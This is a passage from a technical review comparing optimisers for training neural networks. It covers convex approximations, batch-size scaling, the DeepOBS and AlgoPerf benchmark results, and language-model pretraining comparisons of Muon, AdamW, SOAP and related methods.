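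One approximation made the network linear in its parameters but kept the cross-entropy loss, which gives a large logistic regression. The other replaced that loss with a quadratic. The table shows how long each approximation predicted the real decrease in loss to within 10%, as a percentage of the whole training run. Each test lasted 10% of the run, so the maximum is 10. The ranges cover batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences.

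| Starting checkpoint | Linear network, cross-entropy loss | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of training | 0–0.3 | 0–0.3 |
| 50% | 1.0–2.3 | 0–1.9 |
| 80% | 7.1–9.0 | 5.2–6.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 8.4–10 |

Convex approximations work well late in training, when the learning rate is low, but poorly early on, when the network's features change quickly. Even late in training, they describe only the region the optimiser has already reached. They could help with choosing settings for the rest of a run, but not with choosing an optimiser before the run starts.

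Meterez and colleagues also measured the curvatures and found that all but the largest followed a power law. In the convex approximation, the curvature of the ith direction fell roughly as i to the power −0.96, very close to the 1/i that Zhang and colleagues had assumed seven years earlier. The exponent hardly changed with batch size or with Adam's rescaling. For the full loss, including negative curvature, the exponent was about −0.65.

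To predict from such power laws how the loss falls with training time, theorists also need to know how the remaining error is distributed over the directions. Many papers assume that the error falls quickly enough from steeper to flatter directions for the flattest to contribute little. Meterez and colleagues found a much slower decline. For the distribution they measured, quadratic theory predicts that averaging makes the error due to noise fall like 1/T, and nearly all of their tuned runs fitted a curve of that form.

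This disagrees with the 1/√T curves of Bu and colleagues and of Defazio. Doubling the length of a run cuts the remaining error by 29% under the 1/√T law, but halves it under the other. Both kinds of fit also estimate the lowest achievable loss from the data, which makes the two laws hard to tell apart over a limited range. Convex models therefore predict smooth, regular improvement with longer training, but the exponent is still unsettled.

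### Batch scaling and the choice of update rule

The convex bound also gives a rule for changing the batch size. With a fixed amount of data, a batch 16 times larger means a sixteenth as many steps, so the 1/√T rule makes the learning rate four times higher. Dang and colleagues tested this square-root rule for Muon, among hundreds of other rules. On an image dataset, its loss was within 0.006 of the loss from full retuning. On a language model, once batches reached one million tokens, it did worse than leaving the settings unchanged.

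A noisy quadratic helps explain the failure. For an optimiser that steps by the sign of its momentum, the best learning rate grows like the square root of the batch size in directions dominated by noise, but almost in proportion to the batch size in directions with high curvature and little noise. A single learning rate therefore cannot scale optimally with batch size in both kinds of direction.

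Dang and colleagues looked for this effect in a language model by using the square-root rule to raise the batch size from 128,000 to two million tokens partway through training. They kept small-batch updates in only the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions. For most of training, this removed 35% to 59.5% of the extra loss caused by the larger batch. Keeping them in 768 random directions instead changed the extra loss by at most 3%. A convex model had correctly predicted where the square-root rule, also a convex rule, would go wrong.

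Predicting the best update rule is harder because the bound for schedules depends on the step sizes, the starting distance and the size of the gradients, but has no term for the difference between AdamW and Muon. When Bu and colleagues applied the bound to both, they had to tune the learning rate separately for each, using a peak rate of 0.3/√T for AdamW and 10/√T for their Muon variant. Someone could compare the two by fitting both curves to short runs and extrapolating, but the ranking would come from those runs and not from convex theory.

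The noisy quadratic predicts a little more, including the correct result that stronger preconditioning would help more as batch size grew. But Zhang and colleagues represented preconditioning by a power of the true curvature rather than modelling Adam or K-FAC directly. This is too coarse to rank closely matched optimisers such as SOAP and Shampoo, which Dang and colleagues could rank only by training language models with both.

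## Comparisons across many kinds of network

Researchers can rank closely matched optimisers by training a network with each, but the ranking is useful to other people only if it holds on other networks. Large comparisons show that it often does not, which limits what any single test problem, convex or not, can predict.

### Fifteen optimisers on eight problems

In 2019 researchers still had no agreed way to compare optimisers for deep learning. Schneider, Balles and Hennig (2019) published DeepOBS, a software package with ready-made test problems, automated procedures for running them and baseline results for the most popular optimisers.

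Schmidt and colleagues used eight of these problems in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*. They tested fifteen optimisers with four learning-rate schedules and four levels of tuning, from default settings up to 75 tuning runs. With repeats, this came to 53,760 training runs.

No optimiser was clearly the best overall. Nesterov's method often beat Adam on image classification, RMSProp was consistently best at predicting the text of *War and Peace*, and Adam and its close relatives did best on the autoencoders. Trying several optimisers with default settings and keeping the best worked about as well as tuning a single one. Repeating the tuning with new random seeds could change an optimiser's rank on a problem.

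One of the eight problems is a convex quadratic with noisy gradients, so the results also test a convex benchmark directly. Plain SGD had the lowest average loss on the quadratic but the second-lowest accuracy on CIFAR-100. The table gives the rank correlation between the order of all fifteen optimisers on the quadratic and their order on each network, after 75 tuning runs with a constant learning rate. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

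| Network | Rank correlation with the quadratic |
|---|---|
| MNIST, autoencoder | 0.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST, autoencoder | 0.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST, classifier | −0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.11 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | −0.55 |
| *War and Peace*, next character | 0.23 |

The average rank correlation between the quadratic and the networks is −0.13, so the order on the quadratic did not help predict the order on a network. The order on one network did not generally help predict the order on another either, as the average rank correlation over all 21 pairs of networks is −0.01. The clear exception is the pair of autoencoders, which do the same task on different images and have a rank correlation of 0.95. Having a similar task evidently helped prediction much more than both problems being networks.

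Noise explains part of these low correlations. On the quadratic, twelve of the fifteen average losses were between 86.2 and 87.7, while SGD's loss had a standard deviation of 3.4 across ten runs. Many of the differences on the networks were also small. Schmidt and colleagues did not test transformers or use ImageNet, so their comparison left out the language models on which Adam's lead over SGD is largest.

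### How AlgoPerf works

Schmidt and colleagues compared results after a fixed number of passes over the data, which does not show how long each optimiser took. AlgoPerf, a benchmark proposed by George Dahl and others in 2023, measures time instead. The current version, described by Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, has nine workloads, each a fixed combination of dataset, model, loss and target.

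| Task | Network | Target on validation data | Base time limit (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on adverts | DLRM | cross-entropy of 0.1237 | 2.5 |
| Reconstructing MRI scans | U-Net | structural similarity of 0.724 | 0.8 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | ResNet-50 | 22.6% errors | 13.9 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | vision transformer | 22.7% errors | 17.9 |
| Recognising speech | Conformer | 8.6% of words wrong | 12.1 |
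| Recognising speech | DeepSpeech | 12.0% of words wrong | 10.3 |
| Predicting properties of molecules | graph network | average precision of 0.281 | 3.1 |
| Modelling web text | decoder-only transformer | perplexity of 22.3 | 8.9 |
| Translating text | transformer | BLEU score of 30.8 | 4.5 |

A submission's result on a workload is its time to target, the wall-clock time it needs to reach the validation target on fixed hardware, now four Nvidia A100 GPUs. An optimiser that needs 20% fewer steps but takes 30% longer per step is therefore 4% slower. A submission that does not reach the target within the time limit fails the workload.

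Teams can choose the update rule, the learning-rate schedule, how batches are put together and the batch size. They cannot change the network, and only the batch size may be set separately for each workload. These rules reduce the risk that gains from a better network, or from settings picked by hand for one task, are mistaken for gains from a better optimiser.

AlgoPerf combines results across workloads using performance profiles. For each factor τ, a submission's profile gives the share of workloads on which it reached the target within τ times the fastest submission's time. The score is the area under the profile between τ = 1 and τ = 4, divided by 3, so a submission that is fastest on every workload scores 1.

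The same score can be calculated by giving a submission (4 − r)/3 points on each workload, where r is its time divided by the fastest time, and averaging the points. A submission gets no points on a workload if it misses the target or takes more than four times the fastest time. With two workloads, a submission that is fastest on one and takes twice the fastest time on the other scores (1 + ⅔)/2, or 0.83. If it misses the target on the other workload, it scores only 0.5. Every score depends on which other submissions took part.

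There are two tracks, with different rules for tuning. In the externally tuned track, each team supplies a range or list of settings that is the same for all workloads. The organisers try five settings from it on each workload and count only the fastest run. In the self-tuning track, a submission gets no separate trials. It must use one configuration for every workload or adjust its settings during the run, and any time it spends adjusting them counts.

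### The first competition

Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, analysed the first AlgoPerf competition, which drew 18 submissions from 10 teams. The competition used eight workloads, all of the above except web text, and took about 4,000 training runs on machines with eight older V100 GPUs each.

Distributed Shampoo, a version of Shampoo from researchers at Meta, won the externally tuned track with a score of 0.778. The baseline, NAdamW (AdamW with Nesterov momentum), scored 0.571. Distributed Shampoo took 28% less wall-clock time on average.

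Schedule-Free AdamW, which replaces learning-rate decay with averaging, won the self-tuning track by a smaller margin. It scored 0.854 against 0.819 for the baseline and took 8% less time. No other self-tuning submission beat the baseline. Schedule-Free AdamW was also about 10% faster than the externally tuned baseline on the seven workloads that both completed, even though that baseline had five tries at each.

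The table shows times in the externally tuned track as a percentage of the time limit.

| Workload | Baseline | Distributed Shampoo | Schedule-Free AdamW | Fastest submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advert clicks | 94 | 65 | 67 | 65 (Distributed Shampoo) |
| MRI scans | 23 | 15 | 13 | 13 (Schedule-Free and CASPR, nearly tied) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | missed | missed | missed | 97 (Generalized Adam) |
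| ImageNet, vision transformer | 91 | 43 | 57 | 43 (Distributed Shampoo) |
| Speech, Conformer | 90 | 78 | 92 | 71 (Amos) |
| Speech, DeepSpeech | 65 | 62 | 78 | 57 (Amos) |
| Molecules | 42 | 18 | 29 | 12 (CASPR) |
| Translation | 86 | 80 | 33 | 33 (Schedule-Free) |

Distributed Shampoo took less time than the baseline on all seven workloads that both completed, from 5% less on DeepSpeech to 57% less on molecules. It was the fastest submission on only two workloads, and on translation it took 2.4 times as long as Schedule-Free AdamW. Five submissions were each fastest on at least one workload.

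Only Generalized Adam reliably reached the target on ResNet-50. Distributed Shampoo and the baseline each reached it in some repetitions but fell just short in the others. Generalized Adam's settings covered AdamW, NAdamW and SGD with or without momentum, so it could use a different update rule on each workload.

The gap between Distributed Shampoo and Schedule-Free AdamW depended heavily on a rule that a submission lost its points on a workload if it did badly on a slightly altered version of the same network. Schedule-Free AdamW lost its points on the molecule workload this way. Without the rule, Distributed Shampoo scores 0.778 and Schedule-Free AdamW scores 0.774. Kasimbeg and colleagues recommended dropping the altered versions, mainly because running them took a lot of compute.

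Leaving out any single workload hardly changed the rankings, and the winner changed in only one case. But on a subset of three workloads (advert clicks, molecules and translation), Schedule-Free AdamW beat the overall winner, Distributed Shampoo, by 0.842 to 0.785. Many papers on new optimisers test on fewer than three networks.

Convex theory led to both winning methods, but it offers little help in choosing between them. Distributed Shampoo was faster on five of the workloads in the table and Schedule-Free AdamW on two.

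### The 2026 results

The results from September 2026 cover thirteen submissions to the self-tuning track. Several are versions of the same optimiser written in PyTorch and JAX, the two main software frameworks for training networks. The table shows nine of the thirteen.

| Submission | Score | Targets reached (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW, version 2 (PyTorch) | 0.568 | 6 |
| AdEMAMix, in effect AdamW (PyTorch) | 0.519 | 6 |
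| Schedule-Free AdamW, version 1 (PyTorch) | 0.467 | 5 |
| NAdamW, the earlier baseline (JAX) | 0.451 | 5 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW, version 2 (JAX) | 0.441 | 5 |
| Muon (PyTorch) | 0.423 | 4 |
| Muon (JAX) | 0.285 | 3 |
| Lion (PyTorch) | 0.278 | 4 |
| AdEMAMix, working as intended (PyTorch) | 0.246 | 3 |

Schedule-Free AdamW came first again, but it missed the targets for web text and for both ImageNet networks. Its JAX version reached the targets for web text and the vision transformer, but missed those for translation and both speech networks. Kasimbeg and colleagues attribute the different results to differences in speed between the frameworks. DeepSpeech runs much faster in PyTorch, while both ImageNet networks run much faster in JAX.

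AdEMAMix came second, but its settings accidentally made it, in practice, a well-tuned AdamW. It adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW's usual one and gradually increases the weight of the slow average over a warmup period. The team set this period to 500,000 steps, but the workloads last only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the slow average had almost no effect.

A separate submission scaled the warmup period to the length of each workload, so that the slow average did take effect. It came twelfth of thirteen. But on web text it reached the target in 27% of the time limit, against 38% for the version that was really AdamW. Judged on that workload alone, AdEMAMix would have looked like a clear improvement.

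Version 2 of Schedule-Free AdamW improved partly because of a fix that has no counterpart in logistic regression. Batch normalisation stores running statistics of each layer's outputs for use when the network is evaluated. Schedule-Free computes gradients at one set of weights but evaluates the network at another, averaged set, so in version 1 the stored statistics came from the wrong weights. Version 2 recomputes them at the averaged weights every third step. This made training stable on ResNet-50, but version 2 still missed the target, as did every other submission.

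### Muon under different rules

Muon placed sixth because it missed targets, not because it trained slowly. The table gives times as a percentage of the self-tuning limit, which is 1.5 times the base limit.

| Workload | Schedule-Free AdamW, version 2 | AdEMAMix, in effect AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advert clicks | 56 | 59 | 53 |
| MRI scans | 27 | 37 | missed |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | missed | missed | missed |
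| ImageNet, vision transformer | missed | missed | missed |
| Speech, Conformer | 85 | 75 | missed |
| Speech, DeepSpeech | 76 | missed | missed |
| Molecules | 37 | 37 | 11 |
| Web text | missed | 38 | 32 |
| Translation | 43 | 72 | 59 |

Muon was the fastest of the thirteen submissions on the advert-click and molecule tasks. It reached four of the nine targets, which limited its score to at most 0.444, and it scored 0.423.

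Easier targets help Muon a great deal. When all targets were relaxed by 10%, its PyTorch version rose from sixth place to fourth, and at 12% it came first. The AdEMAMix submission that worked as intended rose from twelfth to second at 10%. So several optimisers had narrowly missed some targets, and for many purposes a model that comes close is good enough. But relaxing targets by the same percentage helps much more on some workloads than on others. At 10%, NAdamW reached the advert-click target in about 5% of its original time, but still needed about 75% on web text.

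Counting steps instead of time made little difference. Muon rose from sixth to fifth, but only because the JAX version of Schedule-Free AdamW fell below it. Muon's own score went from 0.423 to 0.422. The step-based comparison is biased against optimisers with slow steps, because a run that hit the time limit counts as a failure even if it would have reached the target in few steps.

Better code and settings changed Muon's rank more. The JAX version came tenth, and in it every GPU repeats the same matrix calculations at each step. The PyTorch version divides the matrices among the GPUs. Kasimbeg and colleagues made the changes one at a time:

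| Version of Muon | Score |
|---|---|
| JAX, original code and settings | 0.285 |
| PyTorch, original code and settings | 0.297 |
| PyTorch, work divided among GPUs, original settings | 0.314 |
| PyTorch, work divided among GPUs, new settings | 0.423 |
| PyTorch, original code, new settings | 0.383 |

The new settings added 0.109, far more than the faster code did. They also made the faster code more useful, since dividing the work added 0.040 with the new settings and 0.017 with the original ones. Faster steps help most when the settings are good enough to reach the target before time runs out.

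### One setting for nine workloads

Kasimbeg and colleagues ran each of four optimisers with 100 combinations of settings on all nine workloads, to separate the quality of an optimiser from the difficulty of tuning it. They measured speed as the base time limit divided by the time to target, so a speed of 2 means reaching the target in half the limit. When a run missed the target, they estimated its time to target by extrapolating its progress, and counted the estimate if it was no more than twice the limit.

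They then compared two average speeds, one using the best combination for each workload and the other using the best single combination for all nine workloads. The fourth optimiser, DiLoCo, takes a number of AdamW steps and then applies Nesterov momentum to the sum of those steps.

| Optimiser | Tuned for each workload | One shared setting | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.973 | 0.927 | 47.0% |
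| NAdamW | 1.509 | 0.989 | 65.5% |
| AdEMAMix | 1.403 | 0.583 | 41.5% |
| DiLoCo | 1.279 | 0.786 | 61.4% |

Muon was 31% faster than NAdamW when each used its best setting for each workload, but 6% slower when each had to use one setting for all workloads. The first comparison is more relevant to someone who trains a single large model and has the resources to tune for it, and the second to someone who trains many different networks with default settings.

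The main difficulty is that settings that work well on one network work badly on another. The learning rate was among the two most important settings in almost every case. For NAdamW, the best learning rates on the two speech networks barely overlapped, even though both networks train on the same recordings.

The comparison is slightly uneven across the four optimisers. Muon has more settings than NAdamW, so 100 combinations cover its possibilities less thoroughly. DiLoCo appeared by far the easiest to tune, with only 1% of its combinations doing badly across the nine workloads, compared with about 70% for Muon and NAdamW. But much of its tuning had in effect already been done, because its highest learning rate was only about 3 times its lowest, compared with 500 times for NAdamW.

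### Twenty-three optimisers on vision and language

Muon looks better in *Evolution of Optimization Methods*, where Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 optimisers on three networks. Two were ImageNet classifiers (a small vision transformer and a ResNet-50), each trained for 100 epochs, and the third was a language model with 60 million parameters. They tuned only the learning rate, and only on the vision transformer, then used the same value for the other two networks. The table shows nine of the optimisers, with ranks among all 23 in brackets.

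| Optimiser | Vision transformer, accuracy (%) | ResNet-50, accuracy (%) | Language model, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 78.3 (1) | 78.0 (1) | 12.4 (2) |
| Kron | 77.3 (2) | 75.2 (15) | 12.6 (3) |
| Lion | 76.3 (3) | 75.6 (14) | 13.8 (8) |
| LAMB | 75.9 (4) | 77.6 (2) | 13.6 (5) |
| AdamW | 75.2 (7) | 76.3 (10) | 13.4 (4) |
| MADGRAD | 74.6 (10) | 76.9 (4) | 474 (14) |
| MARS | 74.6 (12) | 77.3 (3) | 12.1 (1) |
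| Adam | 72.2 (13) | 74.5 (19) | 615 |
| SGD | 64.4 (20) | 75.9 (13) | diverged |

Muon was first or second on all three networks, but most other optimisers were less consistent. Kron, a matrix-preconditioned optimiser, was second on the vision transformer but fifteenth on ResNet-50. MADGRAD, an adaptive method that averages past gradients, was fourth on ResNet-50 but useless on the language model. MARS was twelfth on the vision transformer and first on the language model.

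Even so, the optimisers' ranks on the two ImageNet networks have a correlation of 0.53, much higher than the average of about zero among the seven networks of Schmidt and colleagues. Both ImageNet networks are trained on the same photographs, and the gaps between optimisers are larger, so chance has less influence on the order. Evidently, ranks on one network can be used to predict ranks on another fairly well when the two have this much in common.

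Some of the most extreme results probably come from the settings. Adam and AdamW differ only in how they apply weight decay, yet their perplexities on the language model were 615 and 13.4. NAdam and NAdamW, which differ in the same way, had perplexities of 627 and 15.0. The language model was trained with a strong weight decay of 0.5, which would do much more damage when the optimiser adds it to the gradient, as Adam does. MADGRAD's failure may have a similar cause.

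The experiments have other weaknesses. Reusing the learning rate from the vision transformer puts optimisers whose best rate varies between networks at a disadvantage. Multiplying that rate by five lowered LAMB's perplexity on the language model from 13.6 to 12.3, close to Muon's best result of 12.2. Several optimisers, including SGD, Kron and MADGRAD, trained unstably on ResNet-50 with the intended loss, so Zhang and colleagues used a different loss for them. The language model, with 60 million parameters, is also very small by current standards.

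Longer training narrowed the gaps on the vision transformer. Between 100 and 300 epochs, SGD gained 9.4 percentage points and Muon 2.6, though Muon still led 80.9% to 73.8%.

Muon came first on both ImageNet networks in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, but its PyTorch version missed both ImageNet targets in AlgoPerf. These results need not conflict, because Zhang and colleagues tuned Muon's learning rate on ImageNet and measured accuracy after a fixed number of epochs, while AlgoPerf required one setting for nine tasks and a fixed accuracy within a time limit. The JAX version of Muon, which used other settings, did reach AlgoPerf's target for the vision transformer.

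### What one convex problem could predict

A convex benchmark gives one ranking of two optimisers, which cannot be right for every network if the better optimiser differs between networks. In the 2026 AlgoPerf results, Schedule-Free AdamW did better than Muon on four workloads, Muon did better on three, and both missed the target on the other two. A single ranking would therefore be wrong on at least three of the first seven workloads, whichever convex problem produced it.

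The same limit applies to a single network, so it is not a reason to replace logistic regression with a small image classifier. In Schmidt and colleagues' results, optimiser performance on a randomly chosen network predicted performance on another network about as poorly as performance on the quadratic did.

Convex problems are more likely to predict large and consistent differences between optimisers. Distributed Shampoo beat the NAdamW baseline on every workload that both completed, and AdamW beat SGD on all three of Zhang and colleagues' networks. A convex problem could predict such a ranking if it shared the cause of the difference. Softmax regression with many rare classes, for example, shares the cause of Adam's lead over gradient descent on text. Someone could also build a separate convex problem for each workload, with matching noise and curvature, and get a different ranking from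 each. But they would first need to know which properties of the network matter, and finding out usually takes experiments on the network itself.

Even a well-matched convex problem would lack several things that changed ranks in AlgoPerf, including the batch-normalisation statistics in Schedule-Free AdamW, the time Muon's matrix calculations take on several GPUs, and the need for one learning rate to suit nine networks. Someone using such a problem might correctly predict which update rule makes more progress per step and still choose the optimiser that takes longer to train the networks.

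## Comparisons in language-model pretraining

Training a large language model takes so much compute that developers cannot try several optimisers on the full-size model. They compare optimisers on smaller models, usually with about a billion parameters or fewer, and hope that the ranking holds at full size. These comparisons allow tuning for the one task that matters, whereas in AlgoPerf the same settings must be used for nine tasks. The comparisons usually report a speed-up, the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss divided by the number the new optimiser needs. Papers introducing new optimisers have often claimed a speed-up of two.

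### Tuning AdamW as carefully as its rivals

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested these claims by tuning eleven optimisers separately, including AdamW. They trained Llama-type models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They used one to eight times the compute-optimal amount of data, which is about 20 tokens per parameter according to DeepMind's Chinchilla study.

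The study tuned the optimisers in three stages. First, for six combinations of model size and data, it changed one setting at a time (learning rate, weight decay, warmup, batch size and so on) and kept any change that lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, repeating this until no change did. Second, for six more combinations, it retuned only the settings whose best values had differed across the first six. Third, because a full search for every optimiser at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, it fitted a formula to the best values already found and extrapolated. A full search for AdamW at that size served as a check, and the extrapolated settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best found.

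Much of the advantage claimed over AdamW came from a weak baseline. Many papers had copied their AdamW settings from GPT-3, and changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. The papers on MARS and Cautious AdamW, among others, had reported twofold gains over this baseline.

Giving every optimiser the same settings is also unfair. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion. SOAP, which runs Adam in coordinates computed from Shampoo's matrices, lost its lead over MARS in one comparison when its learning rate was doubled.

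After tuning, no optimiser had a speed-up above 1.4. The matrix-preconditioned optimisers (Muon, SOAP, Kron and Scion) all beat those that scale each entry separately, which had an average speed-up below 1.2. But their speed-up fell from up to 1.4 on the smallest model to about 1.3 on the middle two and 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon and SOAP were hardly faster than NAdamW, and lower loss no longer led to better results on other tasks. AdamW averaged 67.2% on ten benchmarks and Muon 67.0%.

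These speed-ups are measured in tokens, not time. Wen and colleagues cite work showing that a good implementation keeps the extra time per step below 10%. If the extra time were close to 10%, a speed-up of 1.1 would almost disappear.

The speed-up of the matrix methods grew with the number of tokens, although it shrank with model size. Muon was best at up to four times the compute-optimal amount of data, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at eight times. At sixteen times, NAdamW also beat Muon on the smallest model. The ranking could also change within a run, because the loss curves crossed as the learning rate decayed.

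### A second comparison with different winners

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, by Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, appeared in the same month and covers a similar range of model sizes. It is based on 2,900 training runs.

| | Wen and colleagues | Semenov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 124 to 720 million |
| Context length | 4,096 tokens | 512 tokens |
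| Batch size | one of the tuned settings | fixed in each experiment, from 16,000 to 2 million tokens |
| Tuning for long runs | separate, then extrapolated | mostly reused from shorter runs |
| Best optimisers | Muon on shorter runs, SOAP and Kron on longer ones | AdEMAMix, with MARS also ahead of the rest at 720 million parameters |

Both groups found that several optimisers beat a well-tuned AdamW and that the ranking depends on the length of training. Sophia, which estimates curvature and was claimed to give a twofold speed-up, showed no significant gain in one comparison and diverged on long runs with small batches in the other.

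The winners differ partly because Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix. Batch size may explain why MARS did so much better in the other comparison. On models with 124 million parameters, MARS did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens and came second with batches of 262,000. Wen and colleagues' results do not show this effect because they looked for the best batch size instead of comparing several.

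Muon's results also depend on the version. Jordan and colleagues' original Muon did worse than AdamW with small batches, but a version that applies weight decay to all parameters was the best optimiser on the shortest runs.

Semenov and colleagues found that AdamW narrowed the gap to Muon and SOAP as the number of training tokens grew, whereas Wen and colleagues found that the speed-up of matrix methods increased with longer training. These findings need not conflict, because a gap in loss can shrink while the speed-up stays the same or grows. Suppose AdamW's loss after D billion tokens is 2 + D^(−0.3), and it always needs 1.3 times as many tokens as another optimiser to reach the same loss. The other optimiser's loss is 0.076 lower after one billion tokens but only 0.041 lower after eight billion, because AdamW's loss curve has flattened.

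The same caution applies to *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026), which trains a 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 model on 50 billion tokens, about 19 times the compute-optimal amount. Using Muon for the output matrices of each layer kept the loss below AdamW's throughout, but the gap narrowed to 0.017. The result comes from a single pair of runs.

### Whether Muon's lead shrinks as models grow

Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, reported in 2025 that Muon matched AdamW with 52% of the training compute. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) contrasts this with the 1.1-fold speed-up found by Wen and colleagues, and asks whether Muon improves a constant factor or the exponent of the scaling law. If Muon improved only the constant, it would save the same share of compute at every size, but its advantage would eventually disappear if its exponent were worse than AdamW's.

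Wen and colleagues fitted separate scaling laws to AdamW and Muon, using 16 runs in total. The fits predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion parameters with the compute-optimal amount of data. This prediction is fragile, as Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*. They trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with five optimisers and fitted the usual law,

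loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and E the lowest achievable loss. Leaving out one run at a time changed the constants a great deal. For AdamW, A was 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612. The fits gave AdamW larger exponents than Muon, which suggests that it gains more from scale, but also a higher E (2.11 against 1.90), which suggests that Muon wins in the end. Both sets of constants fit the available runs, but they cannot say much about models far outside that range.

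Volkova and colleagues propose a more stable law in which all optimisers share the same exponents and differ only in how efficiently they use parameters and data. They derive its general form from gradient descent on a convex quadratic. Because the law assumes shared exponents, it cannot test whether one optimiser has a better exponent than another. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) instead fits AdamW and Muon separately. The two exponents were nearly the same, about 0.05, and Muon reached a fixed loss with 1.55 times less compute.

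Muon's lead could also shrink because of the way settings change with model size. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo on a model with 190 million parameters. They then used two rules to choose settings for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. One rule adjusts each layer's learning rate so that a step changes the layer's output by a similar amount at any network width. The other halves the weight decay when the width doubles.

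Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept a speed-up of about 1.4 at every model size with both rules, but quickly lost it with constant settings. When Qiu and colleagues scaled Muon's settings in a way that works for AdamW, its speed-up at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1, close to what Wen and colleagues had measured.

Wen and colleagues' procedure could have caused the same problem. They adjusted AdamW's weight decay as models grew, but for Muon they adjusted only the learning rate, because one weight decay had stayed close to optimal in the smaller runs. Their full search at 1.2 billion parameters, which confirmed the extrapolation, was for AdamW. Small errors matter because loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues estimate that, with an exponent of 0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40% in compute.

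Tuning can also reverse how a method's lead changes with model size. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) compares two kinds of weight decay for Muon on very small mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. The newer kind reduced compute by a factor of 1.52 when both used shared settings, but by only 1.03 when each was tuned separately. As the models grew eightfold, the newer kind's lead with shared settings shrank from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte, while its lead with separate tuning grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051.

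Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, also trace the shrinking lead to weight decay. Normalisation largely cancels the effect of a weight matrix's length, so the important quantity is how fast its direction changes. Weight decay controls this indirectly by limiting the length. Their method, Hyperball, instead fixes the length of both the weights and the updates. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon had a speed-up of about 1.1, as before. With Hyperball, Muon's speed-up was 1.2 to 1.3 and grew with longer training.

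*Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) reproduces Hyperball's behaviour by changing only Muon's learning-rate schedule, and attributes that behaviour to a higher effective learning rate early in training. Whichever explanation is right, the speed-up of 1.1 seems to reflect particular settings more than a limit on what Muon can achieve at that size.

### From a speedrun to trillion-parameter models

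Muon became known through the Modded-NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model to a fixed validation loss as fast as possible. Du and Su (2026), in *The Newton-Muon Optimizer*, identify the contest's fourth record as the first public configuration to use Muon. Their variant, which also accounts for the inputs to each layer, needed 6% fewer steps than that configuration but only about 4% less time, because each step took 1.8% longer.

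One track of the contest fixes the model and data and counts only steps. The entries below all reached a loss of about 3.28.

| Optimiser | Steps |
|---|---|
| AdamW | 5,625 |
| Muon | 3,325 |
| NorMuon | 3,250 |
| KL-SOAP with Hyperball | 3,125 |

Muon's speed-up over AdamW is 1.7 here, more than Wen and colleagues found at any size. But the AdamW figure comes from a single run, while the Muon entry was tuned. Tuning may also explain why NorMuon, a variant of Muon, needs only 2% fewer steps than Muon in this table. *NorMuon* reports that Muon needed 6% more steps than NorMuon at 124 million parameters and 15% more at 350 million.

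Muon keeps its lead on larger models, but the lead is hard to express as a single number. In the blog post *AdamW or Muon?*, lucaslingle trained models with 4.7 billion parameters for the same amount of time with each optimiser. AdamW completed 50,000 steps and Muon 43,000, so each Muon step took about 16% longer. Muon still finished with a slightly lower loss, 2.237 against 2.243. Wen, Dang and colleagues trained models with eight billion parameters on 159 billion tokens, using settings chosen by hand for both optimisers. Muon with Hyperball reached a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW.

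Time per step matters in image generation too. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on models of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. At every size, Muon had a lower loss at the same step count for most of training. But AdamW reached intermediate losses sooner in wall-clock time, because Muon needs more computation and communication per step.

The most direct evidence at large scale comes from NVIDIA. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained two mixture-of-experts models, one with 30 billion parameters on three trillion tokens and one with 72 billion parameters on one trillion tokens. Muon had a lower training loss than AdamW on both. The table shows benchmark scores as percentages.

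| | 30B, AdamW | 30B, Muon | 72B, AdamW | 72B, Muon with doubled batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| Coding | 62.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics | 79.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

Muon's benchmark scores were mostly a little higher than AdamW's, but its mathematics score was three points higher on one model and three points lower on the other. The comparison on the larger model is also partly confounded, because Muon's run gradually increased the batch size at the start and AdamW's did not.

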